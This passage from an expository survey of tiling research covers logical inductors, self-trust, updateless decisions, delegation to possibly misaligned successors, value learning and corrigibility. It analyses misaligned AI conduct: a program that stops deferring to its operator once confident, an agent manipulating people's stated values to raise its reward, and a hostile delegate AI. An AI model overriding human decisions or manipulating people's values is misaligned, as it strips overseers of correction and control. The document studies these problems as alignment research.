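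Ind can take values between 0 and 1 because it rises gradually just above the threshold. With a margin of 0.01, for example, a later price of 0.804 gives Ind a value of 0.4. This is the small margin of error that Armstrong's argument required.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, connects self-trust with a second property, *no expected net update*. An inductor's current probability for a sentence is approximately the probability it expects, on average, to assign later. If it expected to raise its probability for a flood by midnight, it would have reason to raise it now.

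### From trusted beliefs to trusted decisions

The self-trust theorem closely resembles total trust, with the inductor's later self as the expert. It is weaker because it holds only in the limit, so it guarantees nothing about any particular day. It also gives little information when the chance that the later probability exceeds the threshold shrinks to zero, because both sides of the inequality then go to zero and almost any conditional probability is compatible with it.

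Dorst and colleagues could go from estimates to decisions for total trust because each option had a definite utility in each world. An agent built on a logical inductor normally has to estimate an action's utility by supposing that it takes the action, and these estimates can be badly wrong for actions it never takes.

Suppose the dam program's early prices happen to imply that opening the east gate would wreck the turbine, so the program never opens it. A trader who thinks the gate is safe can bet on what happens if it opens, but the bet is void every night the gate stays shut. Monday's program and Tuesday's program can agree about the gate forever and both be wrong. Self-trust holds, yet a simple edit that opens the gate would improve the outcome.

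Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* credits Garrabrant with identifying two obstacles to decision theory based on logical induction. One is reasoning sensibly about actions the agent does not take. The other is finding a version of updatelessness for an agent that is still working out the consequences of its beliefs.

### Eisenstat's restricted theorem

Sam Eisenstat, a researcher at MIRI, found a way to prove a tiling result by removing most of the difficulty about untaken actions. A researcher who writes as Diffractor published the proof in June 2018 and listed the obstacles to extending it. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski still described it as a limited result that later work could build on.

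Eisenstat's agent chooses between two actions each day, forever. Its utility is a known, computable function of the whole sequence of actions. The agent can therefore calculate what a different action would have achieved by substituting it into the function. The effect of a single day's action shrinks towards zero over time, so the proof rescales utility each day. Without this rescaling, all choices would look equally good in the limit and the theorem would be trivial.

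The agent compares its own rule with a rival rule B that it could follow for the next c days before returning to its own. The theorem is that, in the limit, the agent expects its own choices to do at least as well as B's. This result depends mainly on two assumptions. The agent must be able to compute B's actions efficiently in advance. It must also learn to value "the action I take" as highly as the specific action it actually takes, even in hypothetical histories where some of its last c actions were different.

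In the one-day case, the agent values its own action as highly as the specific action it selects, which by its decision rule scores at least as well as B's action. For the next day, the proof uses the condition of no expected net update to replace today's estimate with today's expectation of tomorrow's estimate. Tomorrow's agent will apply the same rule to its own estimates, so it will also do at least as well as B. The proof then returns to today's estimate and repeats the argument for the following day, so in this setting trust in later beliefs leads to trust in later decisions.

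The result is narrow because B has to be so predictable. The proof fails if B consults the inductor's future prices or responds to an environment that the agent can't simulate in time. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a rival with computing power similar to the agent's, the case where the Vingean principle matters most.

Treating utility as a function of actions also makes the agent follow causal decision theory. For example, suppose a machine predicts whether the agent will choose heads or tails and pays $1 only if the prediction is wrong. If the machine predicts perfectly, the agent never wins. But when the agent recalculates the game with the other choice, it keeps the prediction fixed, so the other choice always wins. The agent comes to value heads and tails at 50 cents each and "whatever I choose" at nothing, which violates the theorem's second assumption.

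The proof also assumes a fixed horizon of c days. With two possible actions a day, there are 2ᶜ possible histories, so a 20-day horizon requires the agent to learn more than a million equalities. The agent eventually learns them all if c is fixed. If the horizon grows with time, new equalities may appear faster than the agent learns the old ones, and small doubts about each day can add up to serious doubt about a long plan. Forgetting is also a problem, because a later self that has lost information may be a worse judge than the present one.

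### A second attempt in 2018

Two months later, Diffractor tried to avoid several of these limits in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. Its agent estimates the utility of an action by conditioning on taking it, so in the prediction game it correctly assigns both heads and tails a value of zero. It also looks only one step ahead, choosing an action and a successor together. Under four assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility will keep choosing successors that do the same, if it breaks ties in their favour.

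One assumption is that the agent can copy the actions of any rival policy. Diffractor imagines an environment that rewards a particular dance. An agent that half remembers the steps would have a reason to hand control to a routine that performs them perfectly. But if the agent can work out the routine's next move, it can make that move itself and keep its own way of deciding. Two further assumptions are that the agent values its action in the abstract as highly as the specific action it takes, and that the environment is fair. The last assumption is a stronger kind of self-trust, in which the agent accepts its later estimates even when both its present and later estimates are conditional on some further statement being true.

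A commenter objected that logical inductors don't satisfy the last assumption in general, because they need not become certain of a true sentence that their axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Diffractor replied that the proof needs the assumption only for statements about actions, which the later agent will have resolved, but then reported less confidence even in that version. The proof also uses exact equalities, whereas logical inductors satisfy only approximate ones.

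Conditional estimates are reliable only if the agent sometimes takes each action. The agent could ensure this by exploring (occasionally acting at random), but the proof requires it to maximise expected utility every time. Diffractor called the result unsatisfactory, noting that it also doesn't cover updateless agents.

### Which early beliefs should govern later choices?

In counterfactual mugging with an ordinary coin, an updateless agent's prior is easy to identify because it is the agent's probabilities before the toss. Suppose instead that Omega uses the trillionth digit of π, and asks for $10 if it is even or pays the $100 reward if it is odd. A logically omniscient agent has no earlier state in which it doesn't know the digit, but an agent that has to compute the digit has many, and its choice can depend on which of them it uses as its prior.

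If the agent uses a state in which it gives each parity a probability of 50 percent, paying is worth $45. If it waits until it has computed that the digit is even, paying costs $10. Using an even earlier state is also risky, because, as Demski and colleagues point out, a logical inductor's first beliefs can be almost anything, since it has had no time to make them coherent. An early state might give "even" a probability of 99 percent for no good reason, in which case paying would be worth 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 10 = −$8.90. The agent would then refuse to pay because of a belief it would have rejected after a little more thought.

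Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a compromise in which the agent runs an inductor briefly and uses its beliefs to choose a policy for using the results of a much longer run. The short run must be long enough to give sensible probabilities but too short to reveal the digit. This approach handles several standard problems, though Demski doubted that it would provide the insight expected of a real solution. The designer must also choose the length of the short run, and no single length is likely to suit every calculation that Omega might use.

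Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on logical updatelessness in 2023, argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that the difficulty reflects a trade-off that no choice of prior removes. Computing a digit usually helps an agent, but if the agent lets its actions depend on the result, it can lose the benefits of a commitment. Bargaining provides more realistic examples than problems involving Omega. If an agent always gives way when it foresees aggression, opponents who know this will be aggressive. But if two agents try to prevent this by both committing to aggression before either has thought carefully, they end up in a conflict neither wanted.

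Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self still has to decide which later actions should depend on which information, and that agents with different priors will decide differently. Soto's reply seems right, and it limits what a tiling theorem could achieve. The theorem might show that an agent will keep following its early beliefs without showing that those beliefs were good enough to follow.

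Another commenter suggested that agents should update on their own calculations but not on their observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to stop thinking. Soto cited an argument by W. V. Quine to doubt that anyone can sharply separate the two kinds of information. The separation seems manageable for a computer program, because designers can distinguish its inputs from its internal calculations. The more serious problem for tiling is that this agent would refuse to pay after computing the digit, even though it would have preferred beforehand to pay. The commenter accepted this loss and noted that the agent could bind itself in advance, for instance by building another agent. But an agent that wants to do this doesn't endorse the successor it would otherwise become.

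### Treating calculations as observations

Demski and Soto added conditions to logical induction so that they could define a version of UDT for it. According to Demski and colleagues, this version was "not a very good one", and no tiling theorem followed.

Demski and colleagues now want the agent to treat calculations as UDT treats observations. Suppose the possible observations o exclude one another and cover every case. For any statement φ about what the agent does,

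E[u | φ] = Σₒ P(o | φ) · E[u | φ, o].

Let φ describe the agent's response at one observation. If that response doesn't noticeably change the probability of any observation, or the expected utility at the other observations, then the agent can choose it by considering only the branch where it makes that observation, and so acts as if it had updated on the observation. A calculation that nobody is using against the agent would affect its choices in the ordinary way, and a poor prior would do less damage.

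Applying this to calculations requires defining what the agent observes when it only thinks. Demski and colleagues propose treating its complete set of beliefs as the observation, so that a policy assigns an action to each possible belief state. However, the sentences describing these belief states are too long for a logical inductor to price. On any day, it prices only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all of the next day's prices is far longer than any of them.

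In unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe, Eisenstat extends the prices to these long sentences. The extension is called *Bayesian logical induction*. If the inductor supposes that the price list on a later day will be Q, it must adopt the probabilities in Q. This is the reflection condition from the philosophical literature, applied to a whole list of prices. The inductor's beliefs about tomorrow's list must also balance:

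Pₙ₋₁(φ) = Σ_Q Pₙ₋₁(tomorrow's list is Q) · Q(φ).

For example, suppose the dam program gives a flood a probability of 0.4 today and estimates that tomorrow it will give either 0.9 or 0.15. It must give the higher value a probability of one third, because ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.15 = 0.4. A day of further computation then works like an ordinary update on observing that tomorrow's list is Q.

These rules still allow odd beliefs. The program could be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, which would satisfy the equation but give every actual change probability zero. Demski and colleagues suggest two more conditions. *Real-value coherence* requires expectations to add up, so the expected total cost of floods and repairs must equal the sum of their expected costs. Soto's condition of *universal instantiation* requires an agent that believes a general statement to believe each of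 its instances to the same extent, even those too long for the ordinary market to price. The aim is to let the agent's general knowledge about its actions guide its beliefs about acting in a particular belief state.

### A theorem about repeated decisions

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* instead gives the agent many chances to learn how good its choices are. The undated paper appeared on a personal website between September 2025 and June 2026, with no record of peer review. The site's owner, who gives only the name Ed, is a doctoral student in mathematics and lists a "Cyclic ablation paper" among their projects. This is probably Eduard Kapelko's *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), a study of attempts to remove deception from a small language model, which would make Kapelko the author of the tiling paper too.

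The paper lets the agent value its later choice less than Faith in Joint Argmax requires, and proves that the shortfall vanishes on average over repeated decisions. The agent faces the same two observations each round. Each pair of responses (a, b) has a true average value w(a, b), and v is the highest of these values. The agent's regret in a round is v minus the value of the pair it uses. The learning method comes from earlier work by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, in which an agent tests hypotheses that recommend an action and promise a certain reward.

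The paper's main conclusion, for every edit m that the model allows, is

(1/T) Σₜ max(0, Êₜ(m) − maxₐ Êₜ(a)) → 0,

where the sum runs over the first T rounds, Êₜ is the agent's estimate of value in round t, and a ranges over ordinary actions. The agent may prefer an edit in some rounds, but the average strength of that preference goes to zero.

An average can go to zero even if the mistakes never stop. Suppose the agent strongly prefers a bad edit in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Through round 1,024 it does so 11 times, or about 1 percent of the time, and the share keeps falling. This would satisfy the theorem, but one such round could be enough to remove the dam program's rule about the marked line. The paper proves that if the best pair is better than every other pair by a fixed margin, the share of rounds in which the agent chooses a worse pair goes to zero, but this still allows infinitely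 many such rounds.

The agent's beliefs must meet what the paper calls the *Minimal Condition for Rationality*, which has two parts and applies only to the propositions the agent uses to make its choices. First, the agent's probabilities for comparisons such as "this response is better than that one" must not be wrong on average over any infinite set of rounds that it could pick out with its limited computing power. Second, rewards must average out to the true value of each pair over the rounds in which the agent uses that pair. The paper shows that a logical inductor satisfies the first part, because a trader could exploit an inductor that failed it. The second part also restricts the environment, which must give rewards stable enough for the agent to learn from.

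The paper gives three ways to reach the conclusion. The first adds the assumptions that the agent's two choices are independent and that some action at the first observation is best whatever the agent does at the second. The second drops independence but requires the action the agent actually takes at the first observation to be best in this way. Both exclude the game with two rooms.

A more serious weakness of these two routes is that both assume *Action-Coordination Honesty*, the condition that the truly best action at the first observation, among edits and ordinary actions together, is an ordinary action. But a tiling theorem is supposed to prove that no edit beats the best ordinary action. With this assumed for the true values, the proofs only have to show that the agent's estimates approach those values. They therefore remove the assumption of omniscience about values, but they don't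 explain why keeping the decision rule is as good as editing it.

The third route avoids that assumption by making the agent explore. The agent must try every pair of an ordinary first response and a later response infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of rounds. It then learns the value of every pair and eventually uses the best one almost all the time. Fine-Grained Fairness makes each edit worth the same as some pair in the table, so no edit can be worth more than v. The agent's true preference for an edit in any round is therefore at most its regret, which averages to zero. This argument looks sound in outline and explains why the agent gains nothing by editing.

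The exploration this approach requires would be unacceptable in many safety settings. The agent never has to try an irreversible edit, but it must try the action the edit would force. If the dam program can open every gate above a town, it must do so repeatedly. The paper acknowledges that an agent that decides only once cannot use this approach.

Even the third route involves little trust between an earlier and a later self. The learning rule compares whole pairs of responses, so the agent in effect selects its later response together with its earlier one. This overcomes coordination problems, but much of Demski's objection to UDT 1.1 then applies again. The paper also evaluates both responses with the prices of a single round. The successor hasn't computed for longer than its predecessor, so the proof never uses the self-trust theorem. The author recognises that a successor with its own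 inductor would require a new argument, since one inductor would have to trust another.

The paper claims that its Minimal Condition is both necessary and sufficient for tiling, but its argument doesn't establish necessity. It shows that a trader could exploit an inductor that fails the first part of the condition. This means that every logical inductor satisfies that part, but it doesn't show that tiling depends on it. An agent could also not want to edit itself simply because it badly underestimated the value of every edit.

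### The remaining conjecture

Demski and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that some version of their added conditions would let UDT 1.0 work under computational uncertainty and lead to a more realistic tiling theorem. They left the details open, but their outline suggests what a full solution would prove.

Take a Bayesian logical inductor that satisfies real-value coherence and universal instantiation. In each belief state Q, the agent takes the action a with the highest value of E[u | in state Q, I do a], calculated from an earlier state of the inductor. The conjecture is then that for every permitted edit m,

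E[u | in state Q, I do m] ≤ maxₐ E[u | in state Q, I do a],

where a ranges over ordinary actions, either exactly or with an error that vanishes as the inductor computes for longer. The proof could assume a fair environment and exclude coordination problems, but it could not assume that the agent already knows what its successor will choose or exactly how much that choice will be worth. It would also have to specify which earlier state supplies the expectations, and show that the agent learns from its calculations whenever it has no strategic reason not to.

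Nobody had published a proof of this by early December 2026. Demski was closely involved with the problem throughout, but wrote in *Coherent Care* in February 2026 that he had found it hard to narrow many ideas down to an achievable next theorem. The exact conditions on the inductor are still undecided, so finding the right statement to prove is part of the open problem.

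## Trusting a successor whose values differ or are uncertain

In the results so far, the predecessor and the successor want the same things. Suppose the dam program must send its only repair crew to the east or west gate before a storm. One gate has jammed, and the program thinks each is equally likely to be the jammed one. Sending the crew to the jammed gate is worth 10 and sending it to the other is worth 0, so choosing now has an expected value of 5. The successor will inspect the motors before choosing and will be right 90 percent of the time, so leaving the choice to it has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

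Suppose there is a third option, draining the reservoir, which the predecessor scores at −20 whichever gate has jammed. The successor agrees with the predecessor about the repairs but scores draining at 12. It expects only 9 from the better repair, so it drains the reservoir, and delegating is worth −20 to the predecessor. Better inspections wouldn't help, because even a successor that knew which gate had jammed would expect only 10 from repairing it.

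Even if the predecessor fully trusts the successor's probabilities, whether delegation is worthwhile depends on which options are available. If someone locks the drain valves, delegating is worth 9 again, even though the successor's values haven't changed.

The predecessor may also be unsure what its successor wants. If it assigns probability q to the successor liking drained reservoirs, and otherwise expects the successor to share its utilities, delegating with all three options is worth 9(1 − q) − 20q = 9 − 29q. This exceeds 5 only if q is below 4/29, about 14 percent.

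### A theorem about delegating everything

Daniel Herrmann, Ben Levinstein and three colleagues study this trade-off in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, published in conference proceedings in July 2026. Levinstein was also one of the philosophers who proved the 2021 theorems on total trust.

In their model, the predecessor has probabilities π over a finite list of worlds and a utility function u over consequences. An act assigns a consequence to each world. The successor's probabilities and utilities, which together we can call its *profile*, may differ from world to world. From any menu A, the successor picks the act B(A) that scores best by its own profile. The predecessor *values* the successor if, for every menu A and every act a on it,

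E_π[u(B(A))] ≥ E_π[u(a)].

Herrmann and colleagues prove that this holds if and only if the successor shares every strict preference between acts that the predecessor would have on learning the successor's profile. This must be true for every profile the successor might have. The two must also largely agree about probabilities. If the successor thinks rain is more likely than snow, a predecessor that learns the successor's profile must think rain is at least as likely as snow.

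The proof constructs a menu on which any disagreement matters. Suppose the predecessor is 99 percent sure that its successor shares its utilities and assigns a 1 percent chance to the successor liking drained reservoirs. One option is to do nothing, which is worth 0. The other is to drain the reservoir if the successor likes draining, and otherwise to do nothing. A successor that shares the predecessor's utilities is indifferent between these options, but one that likes draining takes the second. Delegating is therefore worth 0.01 × (−20) = −0.2, and the predecessor would rather choose for itself. The same construction works for any disagreement to which the predecessor assigns a nonzero probability. A predecessor willing to delegate every possible decision therefore can't assign even a 1 percent chance to misalignment, whereas it could delegate the menu with two repairs and a drain valve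 at a chance of almost 14 percent.

The proof requires a wide range of acts, including conditional ones like this, and a successor that might break ties either way. The successor must also be certain of its own beliefs and utilities, so the theorem, unlike the results on total trust, doesn't cover experts who doubt themselves. This is a significant limitation for tiling.

### When limited delegation pays

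Delegation can benefit the predecessor without such close agreement if the successor's choices are restricted. Suppose the predecessor gives rain a probability of 50 percent. Its successor will forecast either 60 or 40 percent, and the predecessor is certain that it will rain if the forecast is 60 and stay dry if it is 40. The only decision is whether to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. At a price of 0.55, the successor buys only when it will rain, which gains the predecessor 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 on average. At a price of 0.9, neither would buy. At every price, delegating is at least as good for the predecessor as deciding without the forecast, even though the two would still disagree at 0.9 after a forecast of 60 percent, when the predecessor would want to buy and the successor would refuse.

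In another of the paper's examples, an owner can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Always opening it is worth 2 on average. An adviser can look inside a second box, which holds one of the other two values, and so rule out that value. If the adviser shared the owner's utilities, delegating would be worth 2.33. But the adviser either gains an extra 4 or loses an extra 3 by opening the box, and the owner thinks these are equally likely. So the adviser sometimes opens a box worth −5 and sometimes leaves a good one closed. This reduces the value of delegating to about 1.92, which is less than 2, so the owner should decide alone.

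A further example is meant to show that misalignment can help, but its arithmetic doesn't support this. The box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, so an owner without advice never opens it. The adviser can again rule out one value, but values each gain or loss at the square root of its size, and charges a $50 fee. The paper concludes that the owner should delegate, but by its own table of outcomes, delegating loses about $2 on average if the owner pays the fee only when the adviser opens the box, and about $27 if the owner always pays. Without the fee, this adviser is worth about $23, but one with the owner's utilities would be worth about $29, so the difference in utilities makes the owner worse off here too.

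The model also covers *reach*, the range of acts available to the successor, which affects the decisions it will face. Suppose an owner will face one of three boxes at random, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. An adviser with the same beliefs and utilities would face one of these or two others at random, with averages of 2.5 and 5. If each opens a box only when its average isn't negative, the owner expects about 0.67 and the adviser 1.9, so the owner should delegate even for a fee of 1. In an extreme case, the owner would do better by delegating to an enemy, if the enemy's worst option was better for the owner than the owner's best option. Greater reach can also do harm, as it did with the drain valve.

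Herrmann and colleagues use a score, where lower is better, to compare agents that face different decisions. It adds up the losses an agent accepts and the wins it misses, then subtracts the wins it accepts. This equals missed wins minus expected payoff, so an agent can score worse for being sensibly cautious. Suppose the owner always receives 1. The adviser receives 4 half the time, and otherwise declines a gamble with equal chances of winning 10 and losing 12. The adviser has the higher expected payoff, 2 against 1, but the worse score, 0.5 against −1. Comparing expected payoffs would avoid this.

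The paper also reports simulations in which an owner learns by trial and error whether to delegate. A standard learning algorithm settled on the better choice when payoffs varied little, but the paper gives no figures. This method suits frequent decisions where mistakes do little harm, but it would not help an owner decide whether to hand over a dam for the first time.

Little is known about a related work, *Margins of Misalignment*. Demski's *What comes with cheap math?* (2026) calls it unpublished and lists it among works that develop the results on total trust and apply them to AI safety.

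A predecessor that can't improve its successor's values can still limit what the successor decides. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who delegates treatment decisions to an AI that may be aligned or hostile. The designer can set the share of each group that the AI treats and choose the information it receives. If nothing limits how well that information might predict who will benefit, any gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case.

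### Learning values from people who know them

A successor can start out unsure what its predecessor wants and try to learn it, instead of having fixed values that may be wrong. This idea underlies *assistance games*, part of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's approach to alignment. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) describes them as cooperative decision problems in which the system has incomplete information about people's preferences. The best-known version is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016. In CIRL, a person and a machine receive the same reward, which depends on values that the person knows and over which the machine has only a prior.

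Suppose the dam's operator cares about either power or fish, and the program assigns each a probability of one half. The right water flow is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, so choosing now has an expected value of 5. If the program first lets the operator set the flow for a day and then copies the setting, the expected value from then on is 10. Watching the operator and asking questions are useful to the program because its goal is to satisfy the operator's values.

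In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski objects that CIRL assumes people know their own values. Suppose the operator's first choice matches what they would want after careful thought only 70 percent of the time, and that a matching choice is worth 10 and any other is worth 0. Copying the first choice is then worth 7 on average, but the program expects 10. If the program also assumes that the operator never makes mistakes, it becomes certain of the operator's values after one choice. It then gives a later change of mind zero probability, so it couldn't learn from one. CIRL precisely models learning from someone who knows what they want, but it doesn't give people who are unsure of their values a reason to trust the program.

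### Open-minded updatelessness

An updateless agent has a similar problem with its prior, because it keeps judging policies by probabilities from a time when it knew less. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin let an agent revise its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had overlooked. The agent then follows the policy that would have been best to choose at the start under the revised prior.

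Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Alice scores 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. The other driver can predict her policy, so if she commits to never swerving, he will swerve. But suppose he keeps coming, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some drivers never swerve. If she should have given such drivers a prior probability of p, her expected score from never swerving was −10p. Her expected score from swerving whenever the other driver keeps coming was −1, which is better if p is above 10 percent. A *closed-minded* agent would ignore the new possibility and risk the crash.

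Others can also exploit an agent's open-mindedness. A normal driver who foresees that Alice will start to worry about reckless drivers can deliberately keep driving towards her, so that she swerves and gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They favour following that policy anyway.

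They leave the tiling question of whether an open-minded agent would edit itself to be closed-minded for later work. They suggest that it might if other agents could predict a fixed policy more easily, or if it expected open-mindedness to give it beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. So far, there are definitions and a result about exploitation, but no tiling theorem.

Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that an AI would need a similar ability because nobody can write down the human prior. Suppose designers have narrowed it to two candidates, and only the AI will be able to tell which is right. An AI that is updateless about this might choose a policy that does best on average over the two but is catastrophic according to the correct one. It should therefore update on which prior is correct, while still treating Omega's coin toss in counterfactual mugging updatelessly.

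A commenter replied that the world might respond to an agent's updating in ways that leave the agent worse off, even by its own standards. Demski is willing to assume in a first theorem that this doesn't happen.

The essay also suggests, in an argument Demski calls hand-wavy, treating the choice of prior as a bargain between hypotheses. Suppose an agent has $500, and Omega asks it for $100 on five occasions, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have received $10,000 for each time it would have paid. An agent that maximises expected money pays all five times. But if the bargain maximises the product of the agent's final wealth under the two outcomes, the agent pays only twice. Two payments give 20,500 × 300 = 6.15 million, three give 30,500 × 200 = 6.1 million, and five give zero because the agent has no money left in the outcome where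 it pays.

### From an unknown prior to unknown values

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) develops the bargaining idea into a proposal for unknown values. Suppose people value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and an AI will find out which soon after its designers switch it on. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies. Anything else is worth 0. Always making rainbows has an expected value of 50, while making whatever people turn out to value is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. An updateless AI therefore learns people's values and acts on them.

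This fails if the values are what Demski calls "nosy neighbors", meaning they also concern what happens in other possible worlds. A nosy rainbow-lover wants rainbows even in the world where people value puppies. Under this hypothesis, always making rainbows scores 100 in each of the two worlds, so the policy is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100. Making whatever people value is still worth 95. An updateless AI would therefore make only rainbows, even after learning that people value puppies.

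Geometric UDT chooses a policy by bargaining between the two hypotheses. The fallback is to act as an updateful agent would, which here means making whatever people turn out to value. Among the policies that do at least as well as the fallback under both hypotheses, the AI picks the one that maximises the product of the gains. Always making rainbows is ruled out because it would reduce the value under the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 0. With these numbers, no allowed policy improves on the fallback, so the AI follows the updateful policy.

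One commenter thought that making only rainbows was right, because it has the higher expected value if we believe that both sets of values apply equally to all worlds. Demski replied that people have true values, even if they don't know them, and that bargaining guarantees those values will be satisfied at least as well as they would be under an updateful AI. This amounts to preferring a guarantee to a higher average, which is reasonable for a handover that nobody can repeat.

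However, the guarantee creates a problem for tiling. The AI would gain 5, by its original 50–50 prior, from an edit that made it always produce rainbows. To avoid wanting this edit, it must also judge edits by a prior that reflects the bargain. If it gives rainbows a weight of 9/19 and puppies 10/19, every policy in the example is worth about 94.7, so it has no strict preference for the edit.

Bargaining also fails if one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another. Whatever benefits one harms the other, so the product of gains is always zero and the AI has no reason to make changes that would help all the other hypotheses. Demski expects this to be common when a system learns from a very broad set of possible values, and suggests letting a large coalition of hypotheses reach an agreement without the rest. Geometric UDT is a sketch with known faults, and Demski hasn't proved that agents using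 it would endorse themselves.

### Feedback that may be wrong

People have to provide the evidence about their own values, and some of it will be mistaken. Demski's *Learning Normativity* agenda is about how a system could learn from such evidence. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) starts from the assumption that designers can't write a perfect *loss function* (the measure of error that training reduces), and that any loss function they might use to learn a better one would be imperfect too.

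Suppose the operator marks a gate setting as unsafe but is only 80 percent sure. With *uncertain feedback*, the program can record an 80 percent probability that the setting is unsafe instead of treating the label as fact. With *reinterpretable feedback*, it can also reinterpret old labels. If it finds that the operator was reading a chart upside down and usually got the labels backwards, it might lower the probability to 20 percent. CIRL assumes that people know their values, so the program can allow for mistakes in how the operator expresses those values, but not for the operator being wrong about them.

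The agenda also includes *process-level feedback*, which lets people object to how a system reached a conclusion. The operator might tell the program never to infer that a setting is safe just because nobody has complained about it. The program would have to apply this lesson to similar reasoning elsewhere, since nobody can check every step of its reasoning. A separate module could enforce such rules, but the module itself would then not be subject to feedback.

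Demski therefore wants hypotheses that can judge one another and themselves. It is unclear how to update their probabilities, because each observation would change a hypothesis's probability both directly and by changing the probabilities of the hypotheses that judge it. People may also be worse at judging abstract methods of learning than particular results. The agenda is still a list of requirements, with no theorem of its own. *What comes with cheap math?* cites it as one motivation for modelling people and AI systems as logical inductors, along with the question of how to give an AI moral feedback when we are unsure of the answers ourselves.

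### Several people with different values

Andrew Critch's *negotiable reinforcement learning* concerns a single system that serves several stakeholders with different beliefs and values. Critch's theorem is about *Pareto-optimal* policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one stakeholder without being worse for another.

Suppose a farmer and a power company own the dam, and each scores receiving all the water at 10. The farmer gives a wet year a probability of 0.9, and the company gives it 0.1. An equal split is worth 5 to each. But if the farmer gets all the water in a wet year and the company gets it all in a dry year, each expects 0.9 × 10 = 9, so both prefer this policy. In general, if the stakeholders start with weights w₁ and w₂, a policy that maximises their weighted expected utilities picks, after an observation o, the action a with the highest value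 of

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[u₁ | o, a] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[u₂ | o, a].

When o happens, the stakeholder who thought it more likely gains influence. If the two start with equal weights, the farmer's interests count nine times as much as the company's after a wet year.

Pareto optimality is a weak basis for trust. Giving the farmer all the water every year is also Pareto optimal, because any change would harm the farmer, but the company would have no reason to accept a system that did so. Even under the policy that both prefer, the company will want to rewrite the system after a wet year. Pareto optimality also doesn't ensure that the system will keep its policy when it can edit itself.

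Critch's model has a theorem about Pareto optimality, but there is no tiling result yet that would let several stakeholders trust the system in the deeper sense Demski wants. Such a result would have to guarantee that the outcome isn't catastrophic for any of them, and account for people who misreport their values to gain an advantage. Critch's model assumes that everyone's beliefs and values are known, and that the system and all the stakeholders describe the world in the same terms.

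### Corrigibility as an AI's trust in people

For corrigibility, the AI takes the predecessor's place and the people whose decisions it might influence take the successor's. Demski's Manifund proposal suggests that if designers can engineer trust between an AI and its future self, they may be able to engineer this kind too. Nobody has stated the hoped-for theorem precisely, but it would say roughly that, under suitable conditions, every action m that interferes with people's decisions satisfies

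V(m) ≤ maxₐ V(a),

where V is the AI's own expected utility and a ranges over actions that leave the decision to people.

An AI that is confident in its own judgement will usually violate this. Suppose the dam program thinks that opening the gates tonight is worth 10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, while keeping them closed is worth 0. Its operator will make the right decision with probability q in either case. If p is above one half, the program expects 10(2p − 1) from opening the gates itself and 10(p + q − 1) from deferring to the operator, so it prefers to defer only if q is greater than p. When the program is 60 percent sure and the operator is right 80 percent of the time, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 4. If further computation makes the program 95 percent sure, acting is worth 9 and deferring only 7.5, so a program that deferred only because people knew more would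 stop deferring.

If the AI is the one delegating, the theorem about delegating everything suggests that it will leave every decision to people only if learning their beliefs and utilities would bring its own preferences into line with theirs. An AI with different fixed goals doesn't meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that the people are certain of their own values, which they usually aren't.

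Demski suspects that combining value learning with open-minded updatelessness will offer a clear solution to the corrigibility problem. The hope is presumably that an AI could never be sure enough of people's values to stop needing their judgement, however much it knew about gates and floods. But the AI must also have no reason to change what people say they want. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues found that an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it may manipulate the learning process or refuse to learn. In the example with rainbows and puppies, if the AI's score depended on what people eventually say they value, it could raise its score from 90 to 100 by persuading people who value puppies to ask for rainbows.

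No theorem in tiling research yet rules out this kind of interference. In January 2026, Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* still listed corrigibility among the concepts that the research might soon characterise formally. Most of Demski's optimism came from Eisenstat's *condensation*, a theory of how concepts form, which might help to define corrigibility for agents whose way of describing the world changes.

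## When one logical inductor should trust another

People who hand decisions to an AI are often still working out what they value and learning about everything else. In a 2026 project, Abram Demski and Anson Berns model both sides as logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing progress in AI. They ask when the first should trust the second.

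### Why Demski set updateless agents aside

Demski has written two descriptions of this research for prospective MATS fellows. In what appears to be the earlier one, Demski planned to start with an agent that trusts itself, and considered it more important for applicants to know updateless decision theory than logical induction. The other calls familiarity with logical induction a big plus and does not list updateless decision theory.

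Demski had been looking for decision procedures that would be trustworthy in the broadest possible set of decision problems. The new aim is to model a situation a little closer to that of frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Researchers there must decide how far to rely on a system whose work they can't fully check, and they seldom face anything like Omega's coin toss, so the agents in the new model are updateful.

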